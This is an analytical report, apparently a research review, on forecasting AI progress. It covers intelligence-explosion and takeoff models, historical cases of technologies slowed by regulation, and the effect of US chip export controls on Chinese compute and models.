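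Both estimates rest on the same 27 observations and on the assumption that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The data don't show which estimate is right. That depends on whether a small experiment can show what will work in a large model. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), also calls the evidence on compute mixed. It adds that the gains from automating research have not yet reached the level an explosion needs but are probably getting close.

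*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI can improve research. It can do a larger share of the tasks (capability), or do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already does (efficiency). Neither is enough alone, because if only efficiency improves, a huge workforce of AI researchers has to wait for humans to finish the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more and more tasks.

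Tadepalli estimates a return for both capability and efficiency, meaning the number of times each doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion needs both returns to exceed 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. In simulations that draw every uncertain input at random, 49% end in an explosion. That share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

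Tadepalli counts the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. His result therefore addresses whether AI labour can replace human labour, and the 49% isn't the probability that a software-only singularity will happen. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests that labour may not be the constraint.

The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may also be limited. In *Even after R&D is automated*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) points out that no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. AI researchers can share code and results more easily than people can, but a million of them may still duplicate one another's work. If methods of dividing up research improve too slowly, automation raises the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.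 Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how quickly those methods improve.

### What a shortage of compute does to algorithms

Human researchers could also find improvements that need little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Half of them would have been possible even under a cap of eight high-end chips, or a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

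*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that the largest gains in efficiency come from methods that help mainly at large scale. Companies that kept training bigger models gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while those that kept training small ones gained far less. Some of these methods show little benefit in small tests, so a company without much compute might never discover them. This evidence suggests that a limit on compute, including a regulatory one, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

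The two findings are compatible, because half of the innovations may provide much less than half of the gain. The size of the gain matters more than the number of innovations for forecasting the frontier, so the second paper's finding is more useful here.

However, both describe research by companies that expected compute to keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The Lucas critique applies here too, because the value of λ/β in Whitfill and colleagues' model summarises decisions made under rapid growth, and a law that ended that growth would change those decisions. The proportional rule may therefore overstate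 the effect of a long slowdown, though it could still be about right for the first year or two.

### The AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI can do the research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages, which use the same equations but differ in what drives progress.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder. The 2025 version of the model set the effective compute needed for this by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Since August 2026, the model has also been able to use AI companies' revenue or *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters give uplift the most weight.

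In the second stage, AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher and it can replace the whole research staff. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. In some simulations it then reaches superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration dies out and further progress has to wait for more compute.

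Compute matters at every stage. Faster coding helps less and less, because even a project with unlimited programmers has limited chips for experiments. Better research taste helps more, since it gets more out of each experiment. The model can therefore produce its own version of a software-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. This happened in 38% of simulations in the December 2025 version. With median settings, each doubling instead took 20% longer than the one before.

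In the other 62%, a cut in compute could stop the acceleration. In the 38%, it could slow each step, but AI's improving taste would still make each step shorter than the last. A limit on compute would therefore have more effect if it came before AI had taken over research.

The forecasters assume that growth in the leading company's compute and human workforce will slow in later years as chip production, investment and recruitment run into limits. The December version of their model predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had predicted. About one year of that difference came from slower growth in compute and staff, and another from counting experimental compute as an input at all.

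A simpler model keeps the slowing inputs and drops much of the rest. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reduced 33 parameters to eight. If *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, people concentrate on the remaining 1 − f, and the speed of software progress is proportional to

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is human labour, C is compute, S is the efficiency of the software already achieved, and α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) are the weights on labour and compute. Automation raises the first term, but by less than one might expect. When AI's share of the tasks goes from 50% to 99%, human labour on each remaining task rises fiftyfold. With α at 0.2, inside Kwa's range, research speeds up only 2.2-fold.

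Kwa assumed that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which growth would slow gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. So a gradual slowdown in compute, of the sort engineers and investors might cause, wouldn't necessarily delay the milestone by decades. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a barrier or people slow it on purpose, a possibility the equation has no term for.

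Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model was poorly suited to studying that exception because it applied each software improvement to the leading AI without simulating the training needed to use it. It now simulates the leading AI's training run. This change made the acceleration it forecasts somewhat slower, and lets the forecasters estimate what would happen if a policy took compute away from AI development.

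A user who wants to test a policy has to decide when it starts, how much compute it removes and how long it lasts. The model does not make government action more likely as the Automated Coder gets closer.

### Models in which money responds

Two older models do include human reactions to AI, but only those of investors. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, asked how quickly AI would go from useful to better than humans. His Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI coded and turned into an interactive website, divides economic work and AI research into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe the resulting loop, in which better AI automates more tasks and has more economic impact, which attracts investment that improves AI further. In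 the model, investment accelerates after a "wake-up", when AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks.

Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them, and his settings put the second around 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and that the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

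Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. One part of the model converts spending on chips and research into effective compute, a second converts effective compute into automated work, and a third converts that work into economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to spend each year to maximise the value of present and future consumption. The planner invests more when AI is expected to bring high returns, though building quickly costs extra. In an optional version, the planner is unsure how much compute automation needs and may therefore invest more cautiously.

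No real institution resembles this planner. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out competition between companies, and so can't show why a company might withhold an AI system or rush its release. Its list of additions for future versions includes rules that reserve certain jobs, such as judge and lawyer, for people.

Both models thus include the main reaction that speeds AI up but omit those that slow it down. In Leicht's account, AI's success brings both money and backlash. A model that includes only the money will tend to give dates that are too early, unless it underestimates the money enough to offset the omitted backlash.

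### Politics as an outside input

Some published models let politics respond to AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is the closest to this report's question. It models two countries that consider pausing AI together when one is six months ahead of the other. Each government can join the pause, pay to monitor the other, advance in secret or race openly. In the model, a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe for both countries, but it lasts only while each has time to respond if the other cheats.

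The time a follower needs to catch up with a paused leader shrinks because chips keep accumulating during the pause. In Gan's example, it falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months two years later. At his figure for the cost of monitoring, an agreement is worth keeping only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months, or until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 32, and doubling it means an agreement isn't worthwhile even at the start. The AI Futures Project's plan for a five-year pause would need much more favorable conditions.

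So in this model, compute affects politics, which in turn affects how fast capability grows. But Gan chose the payoffs and most of the other numbers to illustrate the argument, and even where a pause is possible, the two countries may race instead. His model shows when an agreement could hold, but not how likely the countries are to sign one. It also leaves out voters, legislatures and corporate lobbying.

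Other models replace politics with a single rational decision-maker. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), *Existential Risk and Growth*, a planner grows more willing to pay for safety as society gets richer. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the planner pays by diverting part of the economy's output from consumption, which a failure to coordinate could prevent. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) calculates how fast a regulator should let a technology develop while still learning how dangerous it is, but acknowledges that governments may not act even when they should. Some game-theory models have developers and regulators adapt to one another, but a review of them, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), found few attempts to quantify the effects of regulation.

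None of these gives a date for an AI milestone. The models that do give dates treat policy as an outside input, in the form of a path for compute that someone sets in advance. No published forecasting model appears to both predict policy and give dates for AI milestones.

In the earlier example, AI goes from 8-hour to 167-hour tasks in 31 months. If a hypothetical law halved the growth rate of compute as soon as the horizon reached 40 hours, AI would take 45 months to reach 167-hour tasks. If the government needed a year from that point to pass the law, AI would take 33 months, only two months longer than with no law. If the horizon also doubled every 3.6 months instead of every seven, AI would reach 167-hour tasks before the law took effect, so the law would cause no delay.

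Whether human reactions change the course of AI depends on what triggers them, how strong they are and how long they take. A forecaster who applies the same average political delay to every scenario will get the fast ones wrong, because faster progress alarms governments more but also gives them less time to act. Too few laws have restricted AI to estimate these factors from its history, so a modeller would have to look at other technologies.

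## Earlier technologies that were stopped, slowed or kept on trend

### How well trend lines predict

Researchers can test trend lines on old data by *hindcasting*. They take a technology's past prices, hide everything after a chosen year, forecast the hidden prices from the earlier ones and measure the error. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit and compared several rules for predicting it. Two of the rules were

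Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−gt)

Wright's law: cost = B × (total units produced so far)^(−w)

where *t* is time and the other letters are numbers fitted to each technology. Under this general version of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. They performed similarly because production of nearly every technology in the data grew exponentially too, which makes the two laws almost equivalent. Their forecasts differ once that growth slows. Suppose total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so cost falls about 7% a year. If a ban or a recession stretches the doubling time to six years, Wright's law predicts a fall of about 4% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 7%. Nagy and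 colleagues couldn't tell which law was right in such cases, because they had too few technologies whose production had stopped growing exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and that the two usually erred in the same direction.

These tests are good evidence that trends last while people keep increasing their effort. They say very little about what happens when people stop.

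Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts go wrong. They assumed that a technology's cost changes by the same percentage each year on average, plus a random shock that later years don't undo. A forecaster averages the last *n* yearly changes and extends them. The expected squared error τ (tau) years ahead, relative to the normal variation from year to year, is then

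(n − 1)/(n − 3) × (τ + τ²/n)

The first τ is there because shocks accumulate. The τ²/n is there because the forecaster estimates the average yearly change from only *n* years of data, and any error in that estimate is repeated in every year of the forecast. With five years of data, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is five times that of a one-year forecast. In more than 6,000 hindcasts on 53 technologies, errors grew with how far ahead the forecast looked, much as the formula predicts, though the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good years tend to follow good years. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

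Their forecast for solar panels illustrates the method's precision. The price was $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their formula implies a central forecast of about $0.27 for 2024, with a 95% range from $0.06 to $1.24. The actual price, around $0.10, fell within that range, but the top of the range was about twenty times the bottom.

Both groups' samples are selective. Nagy and colleagues used every record they could find with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production, which leaves out anything that people abandoned early or never built. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs weren't clearly falling. Most of the 13 were commodities such as crude oil and corn, whose prices had no trend to break, but one was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

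### Nuclear power

American reactors took 40 to 60 months to build in the 1960s and cost about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026). By the late 1970s, reactors of the same types routinely took 150 to 200 months. Plants finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost as much as nearly $11,000 per kilowatt. South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. South Korean costs then fell for 25 years, to $1,690, before rising slightly for a larger design.

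These figures, in 2010 dollars, come from *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a study of 349 reactors in seven countries by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank. The institute concludes that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accuse the institute of picking convenient data and of using "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. Adding interest would make the slowly built American plants look even more expensive, so the objection about overnight costs doesn't remove the contrast with South Korea. A greater worry is that hardly anyone outside the industry has checked the Korean figures. Construction times are easier to check, and *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*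 (2018) reports that South Korea consistently built its standard reactor in five to six years.

Regulation explains part of the rise in American reactor construction costs. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new rules to half-built plants, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

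*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. For the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, it attributes roughly 30% of the rise in cost up to 2017 directly to safety staff and procedures interrupting the work, and about another 30% to redesign, which was partly for safety. Much of the rest came from badly run building sites. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials.

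The containment building is only a few per cent of a plant's cost, so these shares may not hold for the whole plant. They still make it hard to accept the stronger claim in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive. Pielke's figures show a total rise of about that size, so oversight would have to explain all of it, with no contribution from poor management or anything else. Economic conditions also mattered, as growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973 and interest rates rose. Utilities were cancelling reactors before the accident.

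The reaction greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power in the United States, but only after a long delay. Output more than doubled between the accident and 1990 as utilities finished plants that regulators had already approved, and it has been flat since 2006. Other countries kept adding nuclear power. China generated almost none in the early 1990s and now generates 62% as much as the United States.

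AI Impacts argues that building fewer nuclear plants also slowed the technology, because engineers had fewer chances to learn. The American evidence for this is mixed. Costs rose with experience even within a single design, and in three of the four designs that Eash-Gates and colleagues examined, the first plant was the cheapest. But when a Georgia utility built two reactors after a 30-year gap, inexperienced workers were one cause of the overruns, and the second reactor cost less than the first. If a reaction lasts long enough, the people who know how to do the work can disperse, which keeps progress slow even after politicians change their minds.

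### Supersonic flight and modified crops

The cruising speed of airliners roughly tripled between the mid-1930s and the late 1950s, to nearly 600 miles per hour, and has hardly changed since. The Anglo-French Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but nothing replaced it. In 1973, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. It had reason to expect complaints, because in 1964 the government had subjected Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 sonic booms in six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they couldn't live with them.

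The timing of the ban doesn't fit the end of the trend very well. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, both before the ban took effect. Oil prices then quadrupled within months. This was especially damaging to supersonic airliners because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. Concorde's lift was about seven times its drag, compared with about 17 times for a Boeing 747, so Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger.

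Concorde would probably have sold badly even without the ban. The ban may have had a larger effect on Concorde's successors, since a manufacturer that can't sell a supersonic aircraft for flights between New York and Los Angeles has less reason to develop a cheaper one. The ban applied only to civil aircraft, and air forces kept flying faster than sound. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban, so the coming years may show how much of the standstill in civil supersonic flight the ban caused.

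Politics had a clearer effect on genetically modified crops. The European Union approved no new ones between late 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization in 2006, but European farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially. It is an insect-resistant maize that covers roughly 100,000 hectares or less, mainly in Spain. Worldwide, the area planted with modified crops rose from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019.

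The same seeds worked elsewhere, so technical failure doesn't explain the difference. Economics explains some of it, because Europe grows little soy or cotton, which are among the most successful modified crops. European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soy, so the reaction changed what Europeans grow much more than what they use. It also did little to stop development elsewhere. The German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012, citing lack of acceptance in Europe. An AI law in one region could likewise leave the frontier advancing at nearly its old pace elsewhere, unless the region with the law contained most of the leading companies.

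### Pauses and funding cuts that ended

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years.

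The moratorium had little lasting effect on the field's speed. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it for sale in 1982. The pause delayed some experiments, probably by a year or two including the wait for guidelines. It also changed the direction of the work, since laboratories developed weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The pause was easy to arrange because few laboratories could do the experiments, hardly any company yet depended on them, and the scientists expected it to be short. It also ended easily, partly because no accident occurred. A pause in AI would involve far more money, which would make it harder to begin and give companies a stronger reason to end it.

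An informal taboo can end even more suddenly. Climate scientists long avoided research into geoengineering, such as cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Opposition continued to hold back outdoor experiments, but it no longer held back theoretical research.

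AI research has also lost government support, though because it disappointed people rather than alarmed them. In 1966 the ALPAC committee told the US government that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and after the report funding nearly stopped for more than a decade. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a similarly harsh report on AI as a whole for Britain's Science Research Council, and support for AI research collapsed at most British universities.

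These cuts reduced research in particular places. It's far less clear how much they slowed progress, because computers of the time were probably too weak to do what researchers had promised. Work also continued elsewhere, and a Canadian system was translating weather forecasts by 1977. The British government funded AI again from 1983, largely because Japan had announced an ambitious computing programme.

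Computer chess kept improving through the cuts to AI funding partly because it depended heavily on faster computers, which banks, armies and offices were still paying for. This protection is weaker now because AI companies are among the largest buyers of the most advanced chips. A collapse in AI funding would take away much of the money that improves the hardware.

### Trends that institutions kept going

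In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and forecast that this would continue. In 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years, and the industry stayed close to it for decades, which took a good deal of organisation. In 1987 the US government and 14 chip companies set up a research consortium, Sematech, to which the government contributed about $100 million a year. From the early 1990s, the industry also published roadmaps listing what each generation of chips would need and when. A chipmaker can't use a finer printing process until other companies have developed the right lenses, chemicals and testing machines. The roadmaps gave all these companies a shared date, so they could invest at the same time, and this helped make the forecasts come true.

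They can't have created the trend, which was more than 25 years old when they began. Customers wanted better chips anyway, and shrinking a transistor made it both faster and cheaper. The institutions probably kept the rate steady, and perhaps raised it, as the work became harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Fisher and Severini cite, calculates that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a rise in effort that transistor counts alone don't show.

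Processor roadmaps had projected steadily faster chips, but around 2005 clock speeds stopped rising much because the chips were getting too hot. Companies put several processors on each chip instead. Transistor counts kept growing on trend, but people had to rewrite software to benefit from the additional processors.

Solar power depended even more on policy. In 2013 dollars, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 the price of panels has dropped by about 10% a year on average. For most of that time, solar electricity was too expensive for ordinary customers, so governments paid for research and then paid to create a market. A German law of 2000, for example, guaranteed the owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. In 2018 Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik estimated that policies to expand the market accounted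 for about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. The panels' small size also helped, since factories can make millions of identical copies, while builders have to assemble most of a reactor on site.

The subsidies at first interrupted the fall in panel prices. Demand grew faster than the supply of purified silicon, and prices rose for several years in the 2000s, much as Leicht expects demand for AI to raise the price of computing. Manufacturers then built more silicon plants, and prices fell steeply. When Spain and later Germany cut their subsidies, other countries, above all China, were already expanding theirs. Somebody could have predicted prices correctly by extending the trend and ignoring all of this, but only because one government after another kept paying for solar power.

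Forecasters have more often underestimated the fall in costs than overestimated it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of expert opinion and statistical models across six energy technologies. Every method tended to predict slower cost falls than occurred. Forecasts of use have been less accurate, and too high. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar output and got 20% of all energy consumption by 2027, though they stressed that output was harder to forecast than cost. In 2024 solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. Solar use was therefore far behind the extrapolation, even though the price had fallen on trend or faster.

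### Technologies left undeveloped

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have, because of concerns about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear power, genetically modified foods, recombinant DNA, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and many kinds of medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.

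Grace concludes that restraint is common and that economic forces are weaker than people think. Progress can stall even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939, while bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any incentive to build it as irresistible, when every incentive is finite and something else may outweigh it.

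Some people wrongly thought human cloning was inevitable. Between 1997 and 2002, the magazine *WIRED* regularly told readers that it was coming and that they should get used to it, as Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability*. One contributor, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called fear of clones a form of racism. Many countries have since avoided cloning people, and they didn't need a treaty among all of them to do so. But few people wanted a clone, and nobody had built a large industry on the idea, so public disapproval met little opposition.

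AI Impacts has studied three cases in more detail: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and puts the cost of not running such trials for covid vaccines in the same range. AI Impacts compared such sums with annual funding for AI, which was then about $100 billion. Companies now spend several times that, but the comparison still shows that people sometimes forgo very large benefits.

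Both collections have a selection problem. They include only cases of restraint, so they can't show how often people resist a tempting technology. They also tend to miss some of those cases, because a technology that nobody built leaves fewer records than one that succeeded. Estimating how often restraint happens would require a list of technologies that looked valuable and dangerous beforehand, whatever happened to them later, and neither collection provides one.

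The size of the benefit also matters less than who receives it. Cooling the planet might save the world trillions, but no company could charge for it. A vaccine maker would have earned little extra by finishing two months sooner. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting strong temptation. AI companies can charge for their models, so they have more reason to resist restrictions than the potential beneficiaries of geoengineering had.

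Military demand is another difference. Countries that gave up supersonic airliners or genetically modified maize didn't expect that to give a rival a decisive advantage in war. Where governments did fear that, their restraint was less reliable. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to develop them. Grace concedes that the weapons countries have given up may not have been very useful.

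Finally, unlike a reactor, an AI model can be copied, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable computers. This helps existing capability spread, which makes a ban on public use hard to enforce, but it does much less to advance the frontier, because somebody still has to develop the next model. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant long before it is finished, but AI Impacts points out that they may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to carry over better if developing new models continues to require large, easily tracked facilities than if people can do it with ordinary equipment.

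## Limits on chips, data centres and money

The US government has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. In 2026 hundreds of American towns and counties paused new data centres, while investors put more money into AI than ever. Each of these changed one input to AI, so researchers can treat it as a rough natural experiment. To measure its effect, they have to estimate what would have happened without it.

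### The American chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. One aim was to cut China off from the future of AI, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

The first rule was easy to get round because it relied heavily on a limit on how fast chips could exchange data with one another. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that manufacturers could understate that speed, or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. Chinese companies could also use large numbers of weaker chips, which was wasteful but worked. The limits on equipment also fell short. They were supposed to keep Chinese factories at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation of chips (a smaller number means more advanced),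 but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in a Chinese factory.

The US government tightened its chip export rules in 2023 and 2024, then changed direction more than once. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce that system. The Trump administration later decided to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales would help China develop better frontier models.

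It also calls renting chips through the cloud the easiest way round the controls. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole*). The US government tried to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more compute than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already exceed this threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

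### How much compute China has

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the number of simple operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100-equivalents.

Huawei had sold about 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). They amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world total of 20.2 million given in *Largest AI Data Center*. Huawei had also sold 600,000 of an older, weaker chip.

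Cottier and Bye also studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers could use. The site probably has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. It is one of the largest data centres in China, but it has only 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

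*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia this year. A longer analysis by Epoch AI finds that Huawei is currently limited mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside the processor. Chinese factories are learning to make this memory, but by 2028 the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will increasingly hold the company back. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced that year, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

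Huawei's behaviour suggests that China's chip shortage is real. In September it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). China is much less short of buildings and power than of chips. It has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, against 56 in the United States at the end of 2026 (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). The ratio of US to Chinese capacity is about 2.3, compared with 25 for chip production. The capacity figures include data centres that do no AI work, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15, but even a large error would leave chips as the scarcer input.

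Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent, because cloud companies don't publish the figure and apparently don't give it to the US government either (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't enforce its rules without making cloud companies check who their customers are. Estimates based on chips inside China leave out this rented compute, one of the main ways round the controls.

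The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, comes close to estimating what China would have without the controls. If American companies sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so three million of them would have more than four times the compute of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. But the shortage is partly the Chinese government's choice. It has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, and it might not have accepted three million H200s.

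### What the controls did to Chinese models

On the ECI, the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones in mid-2026. Forecasters who use the index suspect that the real gap is larger, because companies can train models to do well on familiar kinds of test and American companies may have better unreleased models. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that researchers at DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in October. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that China would probably catch up during 2025.

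China's shortage of chips would suggest a lag far longer than four months. World computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, if American developers had only Nvidia's chips and Chinese developers only Huawei's, a 25-fold difference in computing capacity would put China about 2.7 years behind.

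Leaks explain part of the difference. Soon after the first rule, the Chinese company iFlytek was renting Nvidia chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Other companies bought chips through intermediaries, and smugglers supplied newer ones until an American crackdown about a year ago. Renting then became more popular. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, got the vast majority of its Nvidia compute from data centres outside China and used it to train its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026.

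Chinese developers also practised *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This gives them some of the benefit of American compute without American chips. Anthropic and OpenAI began to police it much more strictly in September. Chinese researchers say that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts.

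Others credit the controls with making Chinese developers more efficient. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how Chinese companies have released open models that need less compute, and how Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train them. Scarcity probably did encourage this, but it's hard to say how much. American companies are also short of compute, so they too have a strong reason to save it. Distillation also makes a model look more efficient than it is, because its developer's reported compute leaves out what was used to train the American model it learned from. A follower can also save compute by skipping many of the experiments that failed for the leader.

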